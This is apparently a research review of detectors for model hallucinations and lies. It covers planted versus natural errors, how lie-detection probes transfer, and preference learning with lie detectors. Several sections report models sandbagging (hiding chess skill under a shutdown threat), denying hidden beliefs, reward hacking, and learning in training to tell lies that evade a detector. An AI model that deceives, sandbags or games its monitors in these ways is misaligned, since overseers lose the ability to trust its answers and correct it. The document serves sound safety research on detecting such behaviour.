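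Xie and colleagues ran such a test with six models from the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mixtral families, using conversations in which an assistant recommends or sells something. To remove clues such as length and tone, they had a model describe the style of the true responses, then told the model planting the errors to follow that description. This brought false responses 7% to 12% closer to true ones by their measures of distance between texts.

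| Training errors | F1, errors planted by other models | F1, other conversation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One planting model, style matched | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Several planting models, style matched | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| One planting model, style not matched | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| HaluEval's method | 0.760 | 0.807 |

When the same model planted the training and test errors, style-matched detectors averaged 0.938, about 0.09 higher than when different models planted them. Style matching did not reduce this gap. Detectors trained without it did slightly better on other models' errors, and using several models to plant the training errors helped more. Style matching did help when the dataset changed.

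The datasets have three false responses for every true one. If the test sets kept that ratio and F1 was calculated for the false responses, a baseline detector that flagged every response as false would score 0.857, about the same as most of the scores in the table.

Xie and colleagues also ran a test that is more relevant to natural errors, leaving one of their three planted error patterns out of training at a time. The patterns were nonsensical replies, irrelevant content and confusion between entities. On one dataset, detectors that had never trained on nonsensical replies still caught them as well as before, with an F1 of 0.932. Without training on confused entities, F1 for that pattern fell from 0.858 to 0.451. The detectors could not learn to catch this error, such as mistaking one film or product for another, from the other two patterns, and it is probably the one of the three that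 current models make most often. When the training errors came from several planting models, F1 fell less, from 0.829 to 0.762.

Lin and colleagues kept more of the procedure fixed. They used Qwen3-32B to plant errors in reviews for the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, and trained a detector built on the same model to find them. They then had Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B plant errors using the same list of error types and steps. For whole NeurIPS reviews, the detector's F1 was 89.8 on Qwen's errors, 87.8 on Mistral's and 91.7 on Llama's. The ICLR results varied even less.

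They conclude that the detector captures inconsistencies in meaning rather than superficial features of the wording. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that the detector does not depend on Qwen's wording in particular. In every version, humans wrote all of the true reviews, while the false ones contained sentences that a model had rewritten, so a detector could separate the two by looking for machine-written sentences. Having a model paraphrase the true sentences, as Su and colleagues did with real news articles, would show whether this detector does so.

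### Errors that nobody planted

The 1,161 expert-checked reviews test the detectors on text without machine-rewritten sentences. The experts did not see any detector's output, and the detectors had trained only on planted errors in ICLR reviews. Detectors are scored on whole reviews, so flagging a review that contains an error counts as a success even if the detector flagged it for the wrong reason.

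| Detector | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

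Catching 20 of 20 does not establish a recall of 100%. If the true recall is r, the chance of catching all 20 is r²⁰. Setting that chance to 2.5% gives the lower end of a 95% interval:

r = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses one error in six. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is slightly higher, at 86%.

Training on planted errors also contributed little to the perfect score, since the untrained Qwen3-32B already caught 19 of the 20 reviews. Its clearer benefit was cutting false alarms by a quarter. The untrained model caught only 61% of planted errors in NeurIPS reviews, so the errors that the experts found were apparently much easier to catch, perhaps because experts tend to notice conspicuous errors.

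The trained detector behaved differently on real reviews too. On the planted NeurIPS benchmark, the version trained on ICLR reviews caught 85% of the altered reviews, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the unaltered ones. On the real reviews, both figures rose, to 100% and 22%. A lower threshold would also raise both figures, so part of the high recall may come from a shift in scores. One likely cause of the extra false alarms is that the benchmark's unaltered reviews had been filtered for agreement with the paper's final assessment, while the 1,161 real reviews had not.

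Most of the detector's alarms were false. The experts had found an error in only 20 of the 272 reviews it flagged (7.4%). They may have missed some errors, which would make the detector look worse than it is, but a separate check suggests that they didn't miss many. Lin and colleagues ran a trained detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and examined 200 consecutive alarms, of which 11 were correct. Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

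Someone screening reviews could still use the trained detector to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272. Claude Opus 4.7 narrowed them to 20, of which 17 were correct, and needed no planted errors. It missed three reviews that Qwen caught, but with only 20 positives that difference could be due to chance.

A more basic limit on what this test can show about language models is that people wrote the reviews and made the mistakes in them. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model phi-3 when it had used Phi-2, and another gave a threshold as 0.5 when the paper set it at 0.2. These slips look like planted swaps of names and numbers. But they come from the 11 confirmed alarms, and a detector trained on such swaps is likely to find more errors of that kind. The test is good evidence that training on planted errors can help detect errors that nobody planted, but its evidence about errors in model-written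 reviews is indirect.

*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to create claims with realistic factual errors, designed to make a checker examine each fact and combine information from several sentences. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on these claims, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about a four-hundredth of the cost on a benchmark that combines datasets from research on fact-checking and on grounding model output in documents. So planted errors can produce a detector that is useful well beyond its training data. But measuring how much accuracy the detector lost by learning from planted errors would require a comparison with the same model trained on natural ones.

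Image restoration provides a more direct comparison. Models that reconstruct a picture from a degraded measurement sometimes add structures that were never there. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector trained on 4,350 images, using two kinds of planted errors. Its AUROC on new planted errors was 0.91 when the false structure contradicted the measurement and 0.77 when it was consistent with it. On real failures of restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73. The real failures were about as hard to detect as the harder planted kind, so an average over all the planted errors would have overestimated the detector's performance on real ones.

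Sometimes nobody has labelled the natural errors, so the only result is how many alarms the detector raises. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained a detector for Sinhala-to-English translation errors by planting errors in correct translations. Its AUROC on planted errors was 0.970. It clearly used the Sinhala text, since it flagged only 4.5% of correct translations when they were paired with their own source sentence but 100% when they were paired with a different one. However, a version trained without any Sinhala still scored 0.850, so the edits had left clues in the English.

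Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the detector on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight systems. It flagged 433 translations from the weakest-looking system and 51 from the best. At a false positive rate of 4.5%, it would flag about 67 of a system's translations even if all of them were correct, so all 51 alarms could be false. False positives alone can't explain the 433 if that rate holds for machine translations, but it may not. The researchers warn that the detector will flag too much real output if its threshold is chosen on data where half the sentences are false, and that its ability to catch natural errors remains unverified.

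A small natural sample can also make planted errors look more realistic than they are. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares planted fabricated citations with naturally occurring ones on title length, number of authors and year. It found no significant difference for six of nine types of fabrication. But each type had only about 5 to 20 natural examples, too few to reveal any but large differences, and *HALLMARK* states that this result is not evidence of equivalence. *OptArgus* is better designed for this comparison because it builds both of its benchmarks from the same 484 correct optimisation problems, so the planted and natural errors at least concern the same tasks.

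### Training a model to admit errors

One result seems to favour artificial errors over natural ones. In a LessWrong post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report training GPT-4.1 to admit to wrong answers. Each training conversation has a factual question, an answer, and a follow-up in which the user asks whether the model lied and the model replies truthfully. The wrong answers in one version were ones that GPT-4.1 had never given in ten attempts at the question, while those in the other were its own mistakes on the same questions.

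The researchers then attributed a right or wrong answer to the model and instructed it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake. The confession rate was higher after wrong answers than after right ones, by 48 points for the model trained on answers it would never give and by 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes, about the same as with no training. The first model was also much better at admitting a hidden objective, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor.

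But the training made that model less accurate. On questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, it answered 48% wrongly, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes and 9% for the untrained model. Half of its training conversations had shown it giving a wrong answer, and it seems to have learned to give wrong answers as well.

This is less relevant to detection than it appears, because without the instruction to conceal, even the untrained GPT-4.1 readily confessed to wrong answers. It could therefore already recognise them, and training changed whether it would admit them under pressure. A detector may instead fail because it cannot tell which statements are false.

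In another test, closer to detection, Chaurasia and colleagues showed each model a wrong answer and asked whether it was correct. Both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gives. The model trained on GPT-4.1's own mistakes rejected 47% of such mistakes, while the other rejected only 27%. Training on natural errors therefore worked better for catching them, which agrees with the results from CH-Wang and colleagues' probes. It would also matter how often each model rejected GPT-4.1's correct answers, because a model that is more likely to reject any of its own answers would reject more of the wrong ones.

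To test whether the model learned little from its own mistakes because it believed them, the researchers compared mistakes that GPT-4.1 made in 13% of attempts with mistakes it made in 65%. The two training sets gave nearly the same results. This is evidence against a simple effect of belief, but it doesn't rule out a difference between answers the model sometimes gives and answers it never gives. All of these results come from one model, and mostly from one training run per version.

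## Do lie detectors catch kinds of lie they were not trained on?

Results on lies are harder to trust than results on factual errors because the evidence that a statement is a lie is often weak. A researcher can label a statement as an ordinary error just by knowing the right answer, but labeling it as a lie also requires evidence that the model would have given the right answer to a neutral question.

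### How researchers label a lie

Hopkins and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They asked a model a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief.
2. They asked again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role to play or threatening it with shutdown.
3. If the two answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. They also challenged the model with questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether it stood by the answer.
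4. GPT-5 judged each case, using the correct answer and other details of the test.

In one example, a model correctly said that a rainbow table is the method for cracking passwords quickly. When the user began by saying they wanted to get into their boss's email, the model chose "brute force attack" instead.

GPT-5 changed about 25% of the labels in the last step. The original labels came from simple rules, such as whether a model moved towards a user's opinion after hearing it. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If it first answers correctly and the user then suggests the wrong answer, it will switch to the user's answer half the time even if the suggestion has no effect, and the rule will count each switch as a lie. The labels GPT-5 changed most often came from tests of whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt attributes it to the model itself.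 It changed 46% of those.

The revised labels are better but still uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples, but on only 6 of 10 from games. It was also instructed to count omissions, exaggerations and misleading but technically true statements as lies, which is a broader definition than a false statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer.

A wrong answer key can also cause correct answers to be labelled as lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) checked part of Liars' Bench, a widely used collection of lies by four open models. In this part, a model counts as lying if it gives the listed answer to a hazardous question under neutral wording but a different answer under pressure. A second model disagreed with the listed answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The second model also makes mistakes,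 but some of the responses labelled as lies are probably correct.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In these settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly, denied abilities, agreed with mistaken users, gave false reasons for their answers, or played roles that called for deception. The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied. The researchers trained them on half the kinds of lie and tested them on both halves, with equal numbers of lies and truthful responses.

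On the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Neither training for longer nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

Detectors transferred better between settings that looked similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to work with ASCII text also caught models that hid their chess skill, since both involve a claim of inability. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked fairly well on others. But training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

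A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt and no training. This suggests a developer might do better to prompt a strong model than to fine-tune a weaker one. However, some of the prompts contained the same definitions of lying that GPT-5 had used to label the data, so the score may partly measure how well two models agree when they apply the same rules. In some settings, the system prompt also told the model to lie, so a judge that could read the prompt could easily spot the lie. The result is therefore weaker evidence about lies that a model conceals without such an instruction.

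Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer, and each fits a different part of the results. The first is that models have no access to the causes of their own answers. This would explain why they detected lies better in another assistant's transcript than in their own conduct, although a model playing a role might also avoid breaking character when asked about itself. The second is that some labelled lies are reflexes. The unstable labels for sycophancy support this, since many of the changed answers may have been random. The third is that playing a role changes what a model believes, which would explain why detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

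Sandbagging is harder to explain in any of these ways. A model that finds a winning chess move when asked neutrally, but avoids it when a high rating would lead to shutdown, seems to know the move and have a reason to hide it. This looks like a real lie that the detectors missed, unless the threat makes the model worse at finding good moves.

### Two detectors that seemed general

A general detector that reads a model's internal signals can work only if different lies have something in common inside the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates this with a system that retrieves stored responses. Some of its responses might count as strategic deception by outside criteria, but the lookup process would not link one lie to another, so a probe trained on some lies could not predict others. A checker with access to the right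 answers could still catch the other lies.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported early evidence that lies have something in common. After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each from the same point in the conversation. Some were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", while others were about simple facts or were nonsense. The detector applies the usual probe formula to the list of answers instead of to activations. The researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest, fitted the detector's weights on that model alone, and then left the weights unchanged.

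| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, four versions | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| LLaMA 30B fine-tuned to lie, four versions | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to lie, five versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Lies told to reach a goal, such as a sale | 0.76 |
| Sycophantic answers | 0.42 |

The detector clearly transferred to other models, but less well to lies that models told without being instructed to. Replacing the yes-or-no answers with the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" raised the score on sycophancy to 0.74.

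The detector may have learned to detect a tendency to keep lying. Its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the chance that the model would lie in its next responses, and an instruction to lie could trigger the detector before the model had said anything false. A model that agrees with one mistaken opinion but is otherwise honest would not have this tendency.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported even better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They introduced the paired-instruction method, which Natarajan and colleagues later extended. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations as the model processed simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999 on responses in which the model concealed insider trading, hid its abilities or deceived while playing a role. None of these situations appeared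 in the training data, so the results looked like strong evidence for a general signal of deception.

The published recall was less reliable than the AUROC. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the threshold corrected to flag 1% of honest responses, recall on role-play fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

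A 2026 test on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, found much worse transfer. The smaller models read the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging responses that Llama 3.3 70B had written. Probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 across 30 tests on a different one. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging responses almost backwards, scoring 0.157 to 0.273.

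These results conflict less with the high scores on the larger model than they seem to. The smaller-model probes were trained on datasets of lies that differ in format as well as honesty. Role-play responses are free text, while sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe was trained on the same facts under two instructions, so it could not use format to separate its training classes.

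The layer a probe reads also matters. The score of 0.157 came from Llama 3.1 8B, at a layer a little over a quarter of the way through the model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tested the same transfer from role-play to sandbagging at about the midpoint of the same model and got 0.606. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between layers in Llama 3.3 70B. On false denials of knowledge, a probe trained on paired instructions scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. However, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that some kinds of lie were easier to separate in early layers and others in later ones, so no single depth works for every kind.

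A sandbagging detector can also get a high score by recognising which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89% of deceptive responses when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model. The detector could tell two models' honest responses apart, which shows that it had not learned to detect deception.

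### Choosing better instructions and directions

Natarajan and colleagues respond to poor transfer by fitting each probe to one type of deception. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. The layer may have mattered little because they tried only three layers, all near the middle of the model or later.

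The 70.6% is the share of the variance in probes' scores that the instructions account for, and it doesn't show how large the differences in score were. If all 2,000 probes had scored between 0.60 and 0.61, the instructions could still have accounted for 70.6% of the variance, even though changing them would have moved a score by at most 0.01. In practice the instructions did matter, since on lies about known facts the general probe scored 0.374 and one built from instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

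Across ten datasets, the general probe averaged 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the scores raised the average to 0.797. Luck can't explain all of that gain, because the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

But choosing a probe this way requires labelled lies from the target setting, and a user who has those can train a new probe on them. Probes trained this way scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Matching a probe to the type of deception is more useful if the user can name that type in advance. In a test of this on artificial data, the matched probe beat the general one for 12 of 16 types and was among the three best probes for eight.

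Cooney and colleagues tried the same training data on 31 models and found no overall benefit. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original probe. But they trained one broader probe on the data, so this is evidence against a better universal detector, not against matching.

Yoo and Skapars instead kept one set of training lies and restricted the probe to part of the activations. They found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions in which those activations vary most. A probe limited to the right 8 to 15 components detected the target lies nearly as well as one trained on them. Finding those components took labelled examples from the target, so they also tried a method that needs none. A language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and rated how likely the contrast between them was to apply elsewhere.

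| Target | All activations | 19 components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column shows that the role-play data contained directions that also separate honest from sandbagging responses, as the shared-signal view predicts. However, the method without labels recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, where a user would need it most. All these results come from one model and one training dataset.

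Al Zami and colleagues built a lie detector without labelled lies. They had a model play deceptive and honest characters, averaged its activations for each group, and took the difference as a "persona" direction. On Llama 3.3 70B, this direction averaged 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. The method also did better than ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but worse on Qwen.

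The persona direction partly responds to wording. Liars' Bench includes cases in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A version of the direction built from characters who deny or admit ignorance flagged 88% of these lies, but also 95% of the honest denials, because it had learned to detect the phrase "I do not know".

To separate knowledge from wording, the researchers had Claude Opus write 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They inserted the same denial after every question and computed a "knowledge" direction:

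k = μ(denial after a known answer) − μ(denial after an unknowable one)

They then tested both directions on identically worded lies and honest denials. The last column of the table gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
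| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions on two models and narrowly on a third. The Gemma test contained only 34 lies, so its result is weak evidence. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so a direction could have separated them partly by topic and not only by the model's knowledge.

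Results on outside data were less encouraging. In July 2026, 19 teams entered Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition described by EleutherAI. Al Zami and colleagues applied the sum of their two directions to eight of the competition's ten datasets. It averaged 0.657, which would have placed 16th of 30 entries, while an ordinary probe trained on paired instructions averaged 0.784 and would have placed fifth. The winner of one track had the suspect model judge its own transcript. Hopkins and colleagues also got strong results from prompting.

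### Stronger models and models trained to lie

Most of these experiments use models that someone has instructed or pressured to lie. Developers are more worried about a model that has learned to lie in training, and about models more capable than those in most tests. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both problems:

- A probe of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced.
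- A new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?".
- A classifier on token probabilities, based on Pacchiardi and colleagues' unrelated questions.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's written reasoning and its response.

The first test covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each answered trivia questions it could answer correctly, under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, but there were large exceptions. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test. The judge's performance was close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, probably because those models don't write out their reasoning before answering.

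Models trained to lie pose a further labelling problem. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the sentence regardless of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Lie detectors' earlier failures on these models may therefore be weak evidence about how well the detectors work.

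They trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions the belief, which also affects unrelated tasks. For example, the model uses feminine forms when the user asks it to translate a first-person sentence into French. Another kind deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English.

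The table gives median scores for three detectors on lies that a prompt had encouraged and on lies that came from training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

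The judge did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers kept only cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads the reasoning.

The two probes still tended to rank lies above honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary responses. A badly placed threshold can also produce too many false alarms to review, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found when the data changed.

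Training explains only part of the decline. Cooney and colleagues also told an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender in a prompt and instructed it to deny knowing. The paired-instruction probe and the unrelated questions scored about 0.5 on these prompted lies, so they failed on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its decline on the fine-tuned models seems to come from the training. New kinds of lie and new origins of lying may therefore be separate problems for a detector.

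Surprisingly, the unrelated questions failed, although they had worked very well on fine-tuned models in 2023. Those earlier models had learned to answer every question with a lie. The newer ones hide a single fact and are otherwise honest, so their answers to unrelated questions need not change.

### Should a lie detector flag an honest mistake?

In most of these datasets, the lies are false and the honest responses are true, so a detector could score well by recognising only falsity or only an intention to deceive. These two detectors would give different results when a model is wrong about the facts, because it can then say something false without intending to deceive. The table illustrates this with the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

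| Answer to a neutral question | Answer under test | A lie detector should | A general falsehood detector should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fosse | Fosse | Pass it | Pass it |
| Fosse | Murakami | Flag it | Flag it |
| Murakami | Murakami | Pass it | Flag it |

The third row is an honest mistake. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing truthful models' correct answers with wrong ones, so the models hadn't made the errors themselves. Their detector still gave a low probability of lying, which shows it wasn't just recognising false statements. This is the right result for a lie detector, but it would be a failure for a user who wants to know whether an answer is correct.

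Results from a broader detector suggest that the two tasks need different training data. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) added a small set of weights to a model. These weights stay off while the model answers and turn on when it reviews its own response for misconduct. The training data covered 11 topics, including sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a response) and fabricated statistics. On topics left out of training, the model's reviews were 90.6% accurate, compared with 81.0% for linear probes.

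The method also worked on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in its scoring and to deny doing so. Although its training included no examples of reward hacking, the reviewer classified these responses with 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for Llama without the added training. This is good evidence that some forms of knowing misconduct share a signal that a detector can learn.

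The exception was fabricated statistics, on which the reviewer's accuracy was "very bad" unless the training data included them, though Dietz and colleagues give no figure. They suggest that a model represents what it is doing when it flatters a user or games a test, but can make up a number without representing it as false, so detecting the invention would require a different signal. They did not test this directly. Training on fabricated statistics did help, so responses that contain them must offer some clue. That clue could be a sign inside the model that it is guessing, or just the way invented numbers tend to look.

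Al Zami and colleagues found a similar failure with a model trained to invent academic citations. Their combined detector scored 0.408, and the knowledge direction alone scored 0.239, so both tended to rank the deceptive responses below the honest ones.

Some mistakes may leave no internal sign. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be drawing on a strong learned association between the two. Its activations could look much like those behind a correct answer, and detecting the mistake would then require outside evidence.

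A detector's builders therefore need to decide whether to target lies or all falsehoods, and to include honest mistakes in the test data, labeled to match that choice. Suppose a model makes 100 false statements, of which 95 are mistakes and 5 are lies. A perfect lie detector flags only the five lies, so a user who trusts every unflagged statement will accept 95 errors. A perfect falsehood detector flags all 100, but only one flag in 20 is relevant to an investigator looking for lies.

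## Do detectors hold up when falsehoods are selected to pass them?

Developers can use a detector to discard suspicious answers or to decide which answers earn a reward in training. Both uses remove the falsehoods the detector catches and leave the ones it misses. For example, if a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are false, filtering them with a detector that has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would discard 180 false answers and 40 true ones, leaving 780 answers, 20 of them false.

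| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Discarded | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Kept | 20 | 760 | 780 |

The share of false answers falls from 20% to about 2.6%, so the filter is useful. But the detector has already passed all 20 of the remaining false answers. If the developer runs it again at the same threshold, it will flag nothing, so its recall on the remaining errors is zero. The error rate also can no longer be estimated from the share of flagged answers, because the usual formula gives (0 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about −6%.

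Filtering may not even reduce the number of errors. Suppose all 200 false answers are to questions that the model cannot answer, and the developer has the model try again whenever the detector flags an answer. If every new attempt is also false and has a 10% chance of passing, each question eventually gets a false answer that the detector accepts. The developer then has 200 undetected errors instead of the 20 that would have passed without retries.

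Training can go further still, since a model may learn which kinds of falsehood pass and produce more of them.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

In preference learning, a labeller picks the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the main model to earn high predicted rewards. If a plausible lie fools the labeller, training rewards it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a possible remedy called SOLiD. A probe on the model's activations scores each response for signs of lying. Flagged responses go to an expensive reviewer who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers lies.

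Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. In one example, the finance chief of an entertainment app asks its AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened with recommendations. The system prompt includes a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The assistant discloses this in the truthful response and denies any unusual incidents in the deceptive one.

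Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards: 1 for a truthful response, 2 for a lie the detector misses and −1 for a lie it flags. The rewards set the odds of each choice, so an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12%. If the detector's recall is r, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average reward of

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

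Honesty earns a reward of 1, which is more than indiscriminate lying earns once the detector's recall exceeds one-third. At 90% recall, indiscriminate lying earns −0.7. But a model that tells only the lies the detector misses earns 2 at any level of recall, as long as such lies exist. The scheme therefore produces honesty only if training doesn't lead the model to those lies.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, the results depended on how much the model could explore. When the model was trained with rewards on its own responses, some runs produced models that evaded the detector and deceived in over 85% of their responses. The same training produced honest models when the detector's recall was high enough, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training only on existing pairs of responses, which leaves little room to explore, kept deception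 below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, then tested larger models, using Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Each model generated its own responses during the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept all the models about the same distance from their starting points. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' responses were deceptive.

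When the detector had 99% recall, 34% of the smallest Llama model's responses were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. This decline with size was robust at 80% recall and above, but weaker or absent at lower recall. At 90% recall or more, the larger models also had less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before it, so training with the detector made them more honest overall.

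Recall matters partly because it affects the reward model. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that final models were more deceptive when the reward model scored undetected lies further above honest answers. A detector with higher recall leaves fewer undetected lies in the reward model's training data, which narrows that gap. Larger models also tended to be less deceptive before reinforcement learning.

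But 14% is much higher than you would expect from the detector's recall. If the trained model lied in every response, and its lies were like those in the dataset, a detector with 99% recall would miss only 1% of them. Selection for lies that pass could explain the gap, but there are other possible reasons. The researchers measured undetected deception at the same threshold in every run, which may not have been the threshold used in training. The detector had also learned from other models' text rather than the trained model's own.

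Some of the 14% may not strictly be lies either. In one published example, an activist asks how well a protest is going, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. An undetected response praises her work and warns about police patrols without mentioning the leak. It conceals something important but doesn't clearly state anything false.

### When the training data changes

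The most reliable setup used text from other models to train both the detector and the main model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried using the main model's own responses (on-policy data) for one or both steps. The worst combination was a detector trained on other models' text and applied to the model's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high recall. Training the detector on the model's own text as well largely fixed this for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, up to a recall of 90%.

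These choices affected false alarms more consistently than honesty. All four combinations led to similar rates of undetected deception in the 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model was more honest when trained on other models' responses, regardless of which text the detector had learned from.

Detectors trained on other datasets showed the same pattern. One learned from MASK and another from 612 simple true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark had used. Both led to about as little undetected deception as a detector trained on DolusChat, but they raised many more false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates on DolusChat at 90% recall:

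| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not reported |

The expensive reviewer would have to read at least 430 of every 1,000 honest Qwen responses instead of 19. Hollinsworth and colleagues could also use DolusChat's labels to set the threshold, but a developer who borrows a detector for a new task usually lacks such labels.

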